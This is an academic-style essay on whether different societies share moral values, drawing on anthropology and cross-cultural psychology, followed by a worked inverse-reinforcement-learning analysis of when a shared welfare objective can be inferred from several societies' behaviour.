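In a 1939 critique of ethical relativism, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker asked whether groups that judge a practice differently are really judging the same practice (Ragsdale, *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*).

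Duncker's example was lending at interest, which Sidgwick had also discussed. In biblical times people usually borrowed because they were desperate, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting their need. Under capitalism people often borrow to run a business, and the lender receives a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that lending money had come to have "two different meanings", which people judged differently, and that they had not changed their minds about usury.

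If Duncker's explanation is right, people should still make the old judgment wherever the old kind of loan exists. They seem to, since many people who pay mortgage interest without complaint are angry at lenders who charge very high rates to someone who can't afford groceries.

The psychologist Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. He took relativism's essential claim to be that "one can connect to the identical situation different and opposed evaluations". Asch thought that relativists and their absolutist opponents both made the mistake of treating an act as having the same meaning in every context. Absolutists then call the act wrong everywhere, while relativists treat conflicting judgments of it as disagreement about the same thing.

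This matters for anyone who studies values by questionnaire. In the Rokeach Value Survey, people rank a list of words such as "equality" by importance, and researchers usually assume that the words mean the same to everyone. When Ragsdale asked people to explain their rankings, someone who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from someone who ranked it last. What a word meant to people tended to vary with where they ranked it.

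Duncker and Asch would expect this, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who already dislikes equality may, for that reason, describe it as everyone being forced to live alike. If every difference in approval counts as evidence of a difference in meaning, no disagreement could ever be about values, and the hypothesis can't be tested. The learner therefore has to establish what an act means to people separately from whether they approve of it.

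Sometimes it isn't clear which of the four explanations fits a disagreement. Ragsdale treats the dispute over abortion as a case that fits Duncker's view, because opponents of abortion generally believe that the foetus is fully human and supporters of abortion rights generally deny it. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that shared values applied under different conditions can explain some disagreements but not others, with the moral status of the foetus as one example. Two people could agree on every biological fact about a foetus at twelve weeks and still disagree about whether it is fully human in the sense that matters. Their disagreement then looks like one about values, even though they express it as one about what the foetus is.

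### The birds

Wong's other examples include eating animals. The philosopher Richard Brandt had already looked for a basic disagreement about animals through fieldwork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes how he lived for a time among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, to learn about their ethical views. He published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

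Brandt had a theoretical reason to go. According to the philosophers Doris and Stich, he thought people could justify a moral judgment by checking it against the attitudes they would have if they were impartial, fully and vividly informed, and free of disturbances such as exhaustion or depression. If everyone would have the same attitudes under those conditions, some judgments would be justified for everybody. Otherwise, opposite judgments could be justified for different people. Existing ethnographies could not show whether attitudes would still differ, because they seldom recorded how much of a moral disagreement came from different beliefs about facts, such as religious beliefs.

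Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one informant told Brandt. "Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. He found none. The Hopi did not believe that animals were insensitive to pain or would be rewarded for their suffering in an afterlife. If anything, they considered animals closer to human beings than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnographic evidence was too uncertain to justify much confidence.

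In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams doubts that anyone has clearly established such a case. An ethnographer would have to show that both groups understood the act in the same way, but what an act means to people depends on much else in their lives. The ethnographer would also have to decide who speaks for a culture whose members disagree.

Both problems arise with the birds. The informant may have meant that adults did not interfere in children's games, not that they thought the bird's pain did not matter. An American who winces at a bird on a string may eat chickens that lived in worse conditions, so one reaction is a poor guide to how much that person cares about animals.

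Moody-Adams's objection is also a problem for anyone hoping to find a single objective. If we can't establish that two groups understand an act in the same way, we can't use their agreement about it as evidence of shared values either. People in both valleys might approve of feeding a widow, one group out of concern for her and the other for fear of her ghost.

If Brandt was right, the Hopi and white Americans might agree completely about what makes a human life go well, and even about what makes a bird's life go badly, but give the bird's suffering different weight. This disagreement is awkward because a welfare objective covers everyone affected, so learning one requires determining whose welfare counts and how much.

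### Honour and an innocent man

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for better evidence in experimental psychology, where researchers can ask two groups about the same story. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, reports their two main cases and criticises the conclusions they draw from them.

Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied attitudes to violence among white Americans. In surveys, Southerners were more likely than Northerners to call it "extremely justified" for a man to answer an insult with violence, and more likely to disapprove of a man who did not. The researchers also approached employers with fictitious job applicants. One applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers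 tended to be more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

Doris and Plakias considered the usual ways to explain away such a disagreement. They found no sign that either group was irrational, or that the groups disagreed about what counted as an insult. They also doubted that being quick to fight served Southerners' economic interests.

Nisbett and Cohen think cultures of honour tend to arise where the law cannot protect valuable property. Herders settled parts of the South, and a herder with a reputation for violence lost fewer animals. This explains where the attitude came from, but it doesn't show that Southerners and Northerners now have the same objective, because living in a lawless place can change what people value as well as what works. The attitude has long outlasted the conditions that made it useful. It may have become a value,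 or it may be an old norm that people keep up because they expect others to, as with the Saudi husbands who misjudged one another's views. It is hard to distinguish these two possibilities with an opinion survey.

Critics have also asked whether the two groups disagree about what is permissible. Fitzpatrick reports that Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, suggested that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may consider it permissible to a greater degree.

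Doris and Plakias's other case resembles another of Wong's examples, sacrificing an innocent person to save many. In an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punished someone at once, many people would die in a riot. The authorities did not know who the murderer was, so they framed an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

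The researchers checked for differences in factual beliefs by asking, for example, whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain. The groups gave similar answers. This improves on the Hopi evidence, although the students could still have made different unspoken assumptions, for example about how likely the authorities were to keep the secret.

Fitzpatrick sees agreement here as well. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople, so they apparently thought somebody had wronged the innocent man. Both groups may value individual liberty and communal harmony and differ only about how much of one to give up for the other. He also argues that most moral judgments are quick intuitions that people often cannot explain. If so, a survey records what people's upbringing has led them to feel, and they might agree more after careful reflection. That is possible, but nobody has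 had them reflect in this way, and the learner has only their intuitions to work with.

### The same goods at different prices

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a moral theory as a set of weighted principles for how to value other people, and suggests that cultures may share principles but weight them differently. One of its examples is hiring relatives, which some societies regard as corruption and others as an obligation.

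Suppose a job would add 6 units to the welfare of an employer's brother and 8 to a stranger's. An employer who weights the two men's welfare equally hires the stranger. One who counts a brother's welfare double compares 12 with 8 and hires the brother. Both employers know the same facts and care about both men, but each would find the other's decision disgraceful.

If the weights fundamentally differ in this way, the societies do not share one objective, but a learner could still recover the list of things they both care about. Before concluding that the weights differ, the learner should check the norms' effects. Where courts don't enforce contracts, a brother may be the only employee an employer can trust with the cash box, so even an employer who weighted everyone equally might hire him.

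Researchers who compare many societies may find that they share the same values, share the same values but weight them differently, or hold different values. Much of the best-known evidence supports the first two possibilities.

### Comparing societies by the dozen

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They picked seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that called any of these good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, the behaviour was considered good. In the exception, from Chuuk in Micronesia, people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of the owner.

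This is good evidence of shared content but little evidence about weights. Even the exception is a dispute about weights, since the people of Chuuk were ranking courage above property. The researchers also looked only for the behaviours that their theory predicted, so the result cannot show how much of any society's morality concerns other things, such as food or sex. Cooperation is also not the same as welfare, since helping your group can mean raiding a neighbouring one.

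Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the analysis to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven behaviours, and checked the method against the earlier hand coding. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor variations by region and by how people obtained their food. Counting words is cruder than reading the text, and how often an ethnography mentions a topic depends partly on what interested the ethnographer. The result again supports shared content, but the regional variations are only weak evidence about weights.

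Experiments with money measure weights more directly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another, who can accept the division or reject it and leave both with nothing. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40% and 50%. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues' *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports results from 15 small-scale societies, with stakes of about a day's wages or more. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia. No society's players behaved as if they cared only about money for themselves.

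Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on cooperating outside the family. Individual differences in wealth, age or sex explained little. The pattern needed confirmation because there were only 15 societies and the researchers had ranked their market involvement themselves. In a later round of experiments, researchers measured market involvement by the share of food people bought rather than produced, and found a similar link.

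The game was the same everywhere, and a low offer had the same effect on the other player's earnings in Peru as in Indonesia, so this is hard to count as a difference in circumstances. Markets may explain how people came to treat strangers differently, but as with the herders, that explanation doesn't show that they would now agree.

Some of the difference probably comes from what the games meant to the players. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players sometimes rejected offers of more than half. The researchers point out that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it whenever the giver chooses, so a player who turned down 60% may have been avoiding a debt. The Lamalera, whose crews have detailed rules for dividing a whale, may likewise have treated the money as a catch to be shared. The results are consistent with a shared concern for fairness that people weight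 differently, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from those weights and how much from how people understood the games.

Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, asked people in eight small-scale and two Western societies to judge stories about wrongs such as theft, some committed on purpose and some not. People in all ten societies took intentions and excuses into account, but to very different degrees. Intentions mattered least on Yasawa, the Fijian island with the fish taboos.

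Yasawans usually judge an accident more harshly than a failed attempt to do harm. McNamara and colleagues (2019) tested whether this was because Yasawans have a norm against speculating about what is in other people's minds. Participants who were first prompted to think about thoughts rather than actions judged the failed attempt more harshly. Yasawans seem to consider the same things as other societies but weight them differently, and the weights apparently depend on what people attend to. The finding has limited bearing on welfare, because two societies could rank every outcome alike but disagree about how much to blame someone who caused a bad one by accident.

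The largest of these studies is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), in which Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. Overall, they preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern (including many Asian countries) and Southern (including much of Latin America). The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster.

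Again, the clusters mostly matched in direction and differed in strength. But the participants chose to visit the site, and many were young men, so participants from different countries may resemble one another more than the wider populations of those countries do. A clustering method will also produce clusters when countries differ only gradually.

Most norms concern less dramatic matters. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms, each pairing an ordinary behaviour with a situation. Societies that gave more moral priority to care and liberty and less to purity had more permissive norms overall, especially towards behaviour considered vulgar. But they were stricter about behaviour that seemed likely to bother others in a particular situation.

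This is the clearest evidence here that different weights produce different norms, but it is a correlation, and people may adjust their stated principles to fit the manners they grew up with. It also makes the hypothesis of one welfare function harder to defend. Rules against bothering others plainly concern welfare, but rules against vulgarity may concern it only because people have learned to find vulgarity upsetting. If some people value purity for its own sake, the societies differ about something that a welfare function leaves out.

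### Whether everyone wants to be as happy as possible

The comparisons so far have been about what people owe one another. Societies might agree on that and still disagree about what it means for a life to go well.

Krys and colleagues (2024) argue in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* that the ideal of being as happy as possible is especially characteristic of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They suggest that people elsewhere more often aim for moderate happiness. They propose an ecological explanation, that Western cultures developed in unusually benign environments, where people faced fewer threats to survival and were freer to make happiness a goal.

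An earlier paper, *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey et al., 2018), points to a similar conclusion. Hornsey and colleagues asked people in 27 countries how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and other good things they would choose if they could have any amount. People chose less in cultures that emphasise change and contradiction, such as those influenced by Buddhism or Confucianism, but people elsewhere also tended to choose less than the maximum. Even when asked to imagine a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median participant wanted to live to only 120.

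The four explanations apply here too. Joshanloo and Weijers (2014), in *Aversion to Happiness Across Cultures*, describe people who are wary of happiness because they think it invites misfortune or makes a person worse. Someone who avoids great joy for fear of a later disaster may care about happiness as much as anyone but have a different belief about what causes it. Krys and colleagues' explanation is also compatible with shared values. If people who relax in a harsh environment fare badly, moderation may be the best available route to a good life there.

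In *How Universal Is Happiness?* (2010), Ruut Veenhoven argues that people everywhere judge how much they like their lives, that these judgments depend more on meeting universal human needs than on local ideas of the good life, and that similar conditions make people happy across the world. He accepts that cultures differ more in how highly they value happiness than in what makes people happy. His evidence suggests that the same things make people happy, but it does not establish that happiness is all they want.

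How much this matters depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can say that a person who wants only moderate happiness is mistaken about their own good, as people sometimes are about their health. A desire theorist can't dismiss the preference so easily, because some people may want a harmonious family more than a higher level of joy. If their preference survives full information, a learner that maximised everyone's happiness would give them less of what, on the desire theory, makes their lives go well. (Whether people's reports of their own happiness are comparable across cultures is a separate difficulty.)

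### Winks and cockfights

The discussion so far has assumed that a researcher can first record what people do and then work out what they value. Many anthropologists object that the record is already an interpretation. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) applies this objection to current work on AI, where researchers often try to infer values from behaviour.

She starts with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One man's eyelid contracts rapidly because he has a twitch, another man is winking at a friend, and a third is making fun of the wink. A thin description records the same movement for all three. Telling them apart requires a thick description, which includes intentions and social conventions.

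The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the idea famous with his account of cockfights in Bali. Owners would bet at even odds when one bird was visibly outmatched, and a man might stake a large part of his annual income on what looked like a losing bet. Schmer-Galunder explains that the betting was about allegiance and saving face rather than winning money. A learner that recorded only the birds and the bets would infer that the Balinese liked losing money or could not tell which bird was likely to win.

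The example is a problem for the learner, but it equally supports Duncker's view. Once Geertz explains what the bet means, the strange conduct looks familiar, because people in most places will pay to stand by their friends and keep their neighbours' respect. Thick description is the kind of evidence the third step of the procedure needs.

Schmer-Galunder goes further, arguing that values emerge through social practice and are not properties an observer can extract. If she is right, "saving face" in Bali may consist partly of cockfights and who stood beside whom at them, rather than being a local instance of a general good that a learner could also find and quantify in Ohio. The learner would then be mistaken to look for a common list of goods underlying different societies' practices.

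That seems too strong as a general claim. A child with ciguatera is ill whatever the local practices are, and nobody has to interpret a famine to know that it harms people. The objection is more convincing for goods such as honour, purity and respect, which are also the goods on which societies differed most in the surveys.

Schmer-Galunder notes that anthropologists usually live with a community for one to three years to produce a thick description, and she admits that this is impractical for AI. The comparisons of 60 and 256 societies relied on texts that ethnographers had already written, often as outsiders, and she points out that the discipline developed many of its categories while serving colonial administrations. A report that a people "respect property" may partly reflect the writer's own idea of property. To check this, a researcher has to go back to the people themselves, and can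 do that for only a few societies at a time.

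## Inferring one objective from the behaviour of several societies

Even if the learner knows how often households in each valley share their grain, what happens to them afterwards and what sharing means to them, many different objectives might still lead to the same conduct. Research on inverse reinforcement learning has shown that, in simple cases, the behaviour of one society always leaves a great many objectives possible. Adding a second society can narrow them down to one if the two societies' circumstances differ in the right way and their people want the same things, but the proof needs assumptions that real societies probably break.

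### A household's choice

In the standard model, a *state* is the situation someone is in, and an *action* is something they can do in it. In the valleys, each household is either fed or hungry in a given year, and it can either share its grain or keep it. Even a hungry household can share the little it has. *Transition probabilities*, written T(s′|s,a), give the chance that a household in state s that takes action a will be in state s′ next year. The reward r(s,a) is how much the household values taking that action in that state. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward next year is worth 90% of the same reward today.

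The *value* of a state, v(s), is roughly the total reward a household can expect from that state onwards, with later years discounted. An action's full worth is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states it may lead to.

People don't always take the better option, so the model uses a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its worth divided by λ. The number λ measures how erratic people are. When it is near zero, they almost always do what suits them best, and when it is very large, they choose each action about equally often. With two actions, sharing and keeping, the log-odds of sharing are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of sharing to the chance of keeping. They equal the difference in worth between the two actions divided by λ. Log-odds of 0 mean that 50% share, and log-odds of 0.9 mean that 71%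 do. In the examples below, λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

The model treats a whole valley as one decision-maker. If 71% of households share, each household may share about seven years in ten, or about seven in ten households may share every year while the rest never do. In the second case, the reward the learner infers does not describe any household in the valley.

Noise in people's choices is useful because, if everyone always took the best action, the learner could see which action people preferred but not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators for this reason. So when everybody obeys a norm, their behaviour is poor evidence of how much the norm matters to them.

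### Why one valley is not enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, supposed that a learner knows everything in this model except the reward. It even knows π(a|s), the exact probability of each action in each state. They proved that the learner can choose any value function v it likes, and exactly one reward function will then produce both that v and the observed behaviour:

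r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

The sum runs over next year's possible states. The first term comes from the data. The other terms depend on how much people value the states they might be in, which the data don't determine. An action may be popular because people like doing it or because they like the states it leads to.

Counting parameters gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves the reward with n degrees of freedom. In the valleys, the reward has four numbers and behaviour gives two: the proportion of fed households that share and the proportion of hungry households that share.

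Suppose a household in the upper valley has a 40% chance of being fed next year if it keeps its grain and a 90% chance if it shares, because neighbours return the favour. Let p = 0.5 be this increase in probability, d the immediate value of sharing compared with keeping, and D the value of being fed compared with being hungry. The log-odds of sharing are then d + γpD, which is d + 0.45D when γ = 0.9.

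Now suppose that 71% of households share, whether fed or hungry, so the log-odds are 0.9. They could enjoy sharing for its own sake and not mind hunger (d = 0.9, D = 0), or have no feelings about sharing and want to eat (d = 0, D = 2). The same log-odds also fit d = 1.8 and D = −2, which would mean that people prefer hunger but enjoy sharing enough to do it even though it brings them food.

The formula confirms the second explanation. If v is 2 for a fed household and 0 for a hungry one, the reward is 0.04 in a fed year and −1.96 in a hungry year, whichever action the household takes. The difference of 2 is due entirely to food.

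Watching the upper valley for longer doesn't help distinguish the two rewards. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the data would look the same under either, so no method of analysis can tell them apart from those data alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to problems with infinitely many states and actions.

Researchers often get a single answer by adopting a convention. For example, economists may set the reward of one action to zero in every state. If the learner does this for keeping grain in the upper valley, the formula gives D = 0, which means hunger is no worse than plenty. That is harmless when predicting the valley's behaviour next year if nothing changes, but absurd as a description of welfare. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the true reward of every task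 satisfies a fixed normalisation, which gives each task a unique reward. A learner that did this for many societies would need evidence that the assumption was true of them. Otherwise, some of the similarities and differences it found between their rewards would come from the convention.

Another approach is to prefer rewards with a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards with few nonzero numbers, or whose table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate the whole table. Neither criterion distinguishes liking sharing from liking food here, because the two rewards are equally simple by both measures. The reward is 0.9 for sharing in either state and 0 otherwise if people like sharing, and 2 for being fed under either action and 0 otherwise if they like food. Both tables have two nonzero numbers out of four and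 rank 1.

### What the second valley adds

Suppose every household in the lower valley has a 90% chance of being fed next year whether or not it shares. Then p = 0, so the future doesn't affect the decision and the log-odds of sharing are d. The two explanations now give different predictions, including for a third valley with milder hail.

| Valley | p | People like sharing (d = 0.9, D = 0) | People want food (d = 0, D = 2) |
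|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.5 | 71% share | 71% share |
| Third | 0.25 | 71% share | 61% share |
| Lower | 0 | 71% share | 50% share |

If half the households in the lower valley share, people in both valleys share only for the sake of food. If 60% share there, the learner can solve for a mixture, with d about 0.4 and D about 1.1. (D is the same in all three valleys because next year's prospects depend on what a household does and not on whether it is fed now, and because fed and hungry households share equally often. In general, the value of a state varies with circumstances, and the learner has to solve for it separately in each society.)

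Cao and colleagues proved the general result for inferring a shared reward function from two societies with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if a change to the values of states in one society can exactly offset a change in the other only if, in at least one of them, every state's value changes by the same amount. For such a pair, either no reward function fits both societies or the data determine it except for a constant added to every reward.

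Differences in patience between societies can help a learner tell objectives apart, just as differences in weather can. A village might have the upper valley's hail but a discount factor of 0.5. If its people like sharing, 71% of them still share. If they want food, the log-odds of sharing fall to 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and only 62% share. But the learner would have to know how patient the villagers are without inferring it from the same choices.

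Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into something a learner can check. They put the transition probabilities and discount factors of both societies into one matrix. Each row stands for an action taken in a particular state, and each column for the value of a state in one of the societies. The entries come from subtracting γ times the transition probabilities from 1 where a state is compared with itself and from 0 elsewhere. The shared reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of rows that carry independent information. For the upper and lower valleys, the matrix is:

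| | Upper, fed | Upper, hungry | Lower, fed | Lower, hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share when fed | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Share when hungry | −0.81 | 0.91 | −0.81 | 0.91 |
| Keep when fed | 0.64 | −0.54 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Keep when hungry | −0.36 | 0.46 | −0.81 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the "keep when fed" row from the "share when fed" row gives (−0.45, 0.45, 0, 0). The hungry rows have the same difference, so one of the four rows is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1. If both valleys had the upper valley's hail, the rank would be 2, and the learner would have learned nothing new about the reward by visiting the second valley.

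The condition is often easy to meet in artificial examples. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always the required 35. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing how often an agent slipped to a random neighbouring square was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

A pair of societies can meet the condition and still be nearly useless, because small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimate. To find D, the learner divides the difference in log-odds between two valleys by 0.9 times the difference in p. Suppose it estimates a sharing rate as 69% when it is 71%, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds. Its estimate of D is then off by about 0.2 if it compares the upper valley with the lower, but by about 2.2, more than the value of being fed, if it compares the upper valley with one where p is 0.45.

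The choice of societies matters more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two simulated grids that differ only in layout. Lessons in one grid produced a reward that worked in both, but lessons in the other left an ambiguity that could cause failures in the first. Similarly, a learner may infer less from the norms of fifty villages that share a climate than from those of two villages with different climates.

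### When no single objective fits

Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows for the possibility that no shared reward exists. The hypothesis of a common objective is therefore testable, which it was not when the learner had data from only one valley.

The reward has four numbers, but only three matter, because adding a constant to all four changes no choice. One valley supplies two observations, which is too few to determine the reward, while two valleys supply four, one more than necessary. In general, m societies supply m × n × (k − 1) observations, while a shared reward has only n × k − 1 numbers that matter. Observations from societies after the first few therefore serve mostly to test whether one shared reward fits them all.

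Moving from the upper valley to the lower one changes the future benefits of sharing by the same amount for fed and hungry households, so the log-odds of sharing must also change by the same amount for both. Suppose 71% of both fed and hungry households share in the upper valley, while in the lower valley 50% of fed households and 71% of hungry ones do. The log-odds then differ between the valleys by 0.9 for fed households and 0 for hungry ones, which no reward common to both valleys can produce.

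The third valley is another check. If 71% share in the upper valley and 50% in the lower, 61% should share in the third, so a figure of only 40% would mean something is wrong.

But the shared objective may not be the assumption that failed. The people of the third valley might be less patient, or more erratic, or mistaken about the hail, or the softmax rule might describe them badly. The test applies to all of these assumptions together. A successful test is also weaker evidence for a shared objective if the learner adjusted its estimate of anyone's patience until the numbers agreed. If the test fails and the learner can rule out the other explanations, it has good evidence that the societies want different things, and must decide how to combine their objectives instead of recovering a common one.

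### Weather and welfare

So far the state has been only whether a household is fed. Suppose it also includes whether hail fell this year. Hail affects the harvest, but nobody's actions affect the hail. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, and they proved that when the state includes one, the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, however many societies are observed.

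Any reward that fits the valleys still fits if we add 5 to it in every year without hail, whatever people do. Households now like calm years more, but they make the same choices because they can't bring those years about. The same is true in a thousand valleys, each with a different climate.

Predictions can still be accurate despite this. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid while a random wind pushed it about. They never recovered the reward, but after observing agents under four different wind patterns, they could compute the best behaviour under any other pattern, and they learned nothing further from observing more agents. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls at random, observing two versions of the firm was enough to predict the behaviour of a third. Their general condition is that a learner can predict behaviour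 in a new society from the societies already observed if watching the new one would not have narrowed down the reward any further.

What the learner cannot infer from behaviour matters more when the objective is meant to measure welfare. The learner may predict exactly what people in both valleys will do and still be unable to determine who is better off, because it cannot infer how bad a hail year is apart from the lost food. For example, people may lie awake listening for storms.

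Whether the hidden term affects a decision depends on how the objective combines people's welfare. If the objective is a simple sum, a visitor with one spare sack of barley should give it where it adds the most welfare. The hidden misery of hail makes no difference, because the sack does not change it. A prioritarian objective gives extra weight to the worse off, so the visitor has to know who is worse off, and that depends partly on the hail. The hidden term also matters when people can avoid the hail. If a family can move to the lower valley, the amount of land it gives up to do so is evidence of how much it minds the storms.

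The constant that behaviour cannot reveal raises a similar problem. It does not affect choices when the same people exist whichever option is chosen, but comparing total welfare between populations of different sizes requires knowing whether a life's welfare is above or below zero.

Rolland and colleagues found that restricting the form of the reward can help even here. In the investment model, they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's output, its existing capital and its new investment) and could then recover it exactly. Similarly, a learner that assumes people in the valleys care only about being fed can set d to zero and infer D = 2 from the upper valley alone. Some version of this assumption may be reasonable, but it is a theory of welfare that the learner has assumed rather than inferred from behaviour.

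### Giving each society its own norms

The theorem requires the reward to be identical in every society, including what people gain or lose through their neighbours' approval. This is hard to believe, because people in the upper valley may praise generosity while those in the lower valley take a gift of grain as an insult, and each society's silly rules add their own rewards and penalties.

Let the reward in society i be r(s,a) + nᵢ(s,a), where r is the objective all societies share and nᵢ is a norm term specific to society i. In the valleys, r has four unknowns. Each society adds four more unknowns but only two observations, so the gap between unknowns and observations grows with every society studied. Ten societies give the learner 20 observations and 44 unknowns, and a hundred give it 200 observations and 404 unknowns.

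The problem remains even if each society's norms add just one number, cᵢ, to the worth of sharing. The log-odds of sharing in society i are then d + cᵢ + 0.9pᵢD, so the learner can choose any D and adjust each cᵢ to match the data. If 71% share in the upper valley and 50% in the lower, perhaps everyone wants food and neither valley has a norm about sharing. Or perhaps nobody minds hunger, everyone likes sharing, and the lower valley has a norm against it worth exactly −0.9. Because the learner can fit the data whatever D is, the data can no longer test the shared objective and so do not support it.

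To get an answer back, the learner needs to know something about the norm terms. There are at least three things it might try.

The learner could assume that norms about sharing are unrelated to hail. Across many valleys, the norm terms would then average out, and the learner could recover D from how steeply sharing rises with p. This would be reasonable if norms were mostly accidents of history, but it fails if societies praise sharing more where sharing does more good, as the whalers' rules and the Fijian taboos suggest they might. The learner would then attribute the effect of praise to hunger and overestimate D, and the error would grow as norms tracked welfare more closely. For example, if the true D is 2 and the norm term equals p, the learner will estimate D at about 3.1.

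A second possibility is to observe what people do when nobody else can see them. If 71% share in public but only 62% leave grain at a neighbour's door in secret, public approval adds about 0.4 to the log-odds of sharing. This is a lower limit on the norm term, since people who absorbed a norm in childhood may follow it even in secret.

The most promising evidence comes from one society whose circumstances change faster than its norms. Suppose someone in the upper valley invents a net that stops most hail, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The norm term is the same before and after, so it cancels when the learner compares the two. If D is 2, the log-odds of sharing should fall by 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.72, which lowers sharing from 71% to 54%. The learner has to observe the society after households notice that the nets are working but before people begin to approve of different things. Rolland and colleagues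 point out that their results apply to one agent in a changing environment as well as to several agents in different ones. They had economics and finance in mind, but their results could also be applied to a valley with good weather records.

Measuring the norm term still leaves the question of how much of it to count as welfare. If a household's life goes better because its neighbours respect it, part of the term is welfare, even though people in another society earn respect for something else.

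### Preferences and mistakes

The softmax rule accounts for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. They may plan badly, hold on to bad habits or fear the wrong things. The learner therefore has to infer from the same behaviour both what people want and how well they pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between a person's reward and their behaviour a *planner*, which includes all their reasoning, good and bad. If a learner assumes nothing about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward. They compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Acting on a guess is also risky, because whatever the learner does, it can't rule out a reward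 on which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that the remedy fails. Three foolish explanations of the upper valley are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The people want nothing, and sharing is just what they do.
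- They value each act they perform for its own sake and always do what is most rewarding at that moment.
- They hate each act they perform and always do what they hate most.

Each of these consists of a program that reproduces the people's behaviour plus a few extra lines. A sensible explanation, with real wants and real biases, must also reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

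The problem also has a simpler version. The sensible explanation is that people want food and are fairly good at getting it. Reversing both parts, which adds only two minus signs to the program, gives an explanation in which people want hunger and are bad at getting it to exactly the same degree. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every valley, with or without hail, so observing more societies can never provide evidence against the reversed one.

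The argument relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann had to restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages without being able to say exactly which those are. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the foolish ones, and support this by pointing to the number and variety of human biases. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

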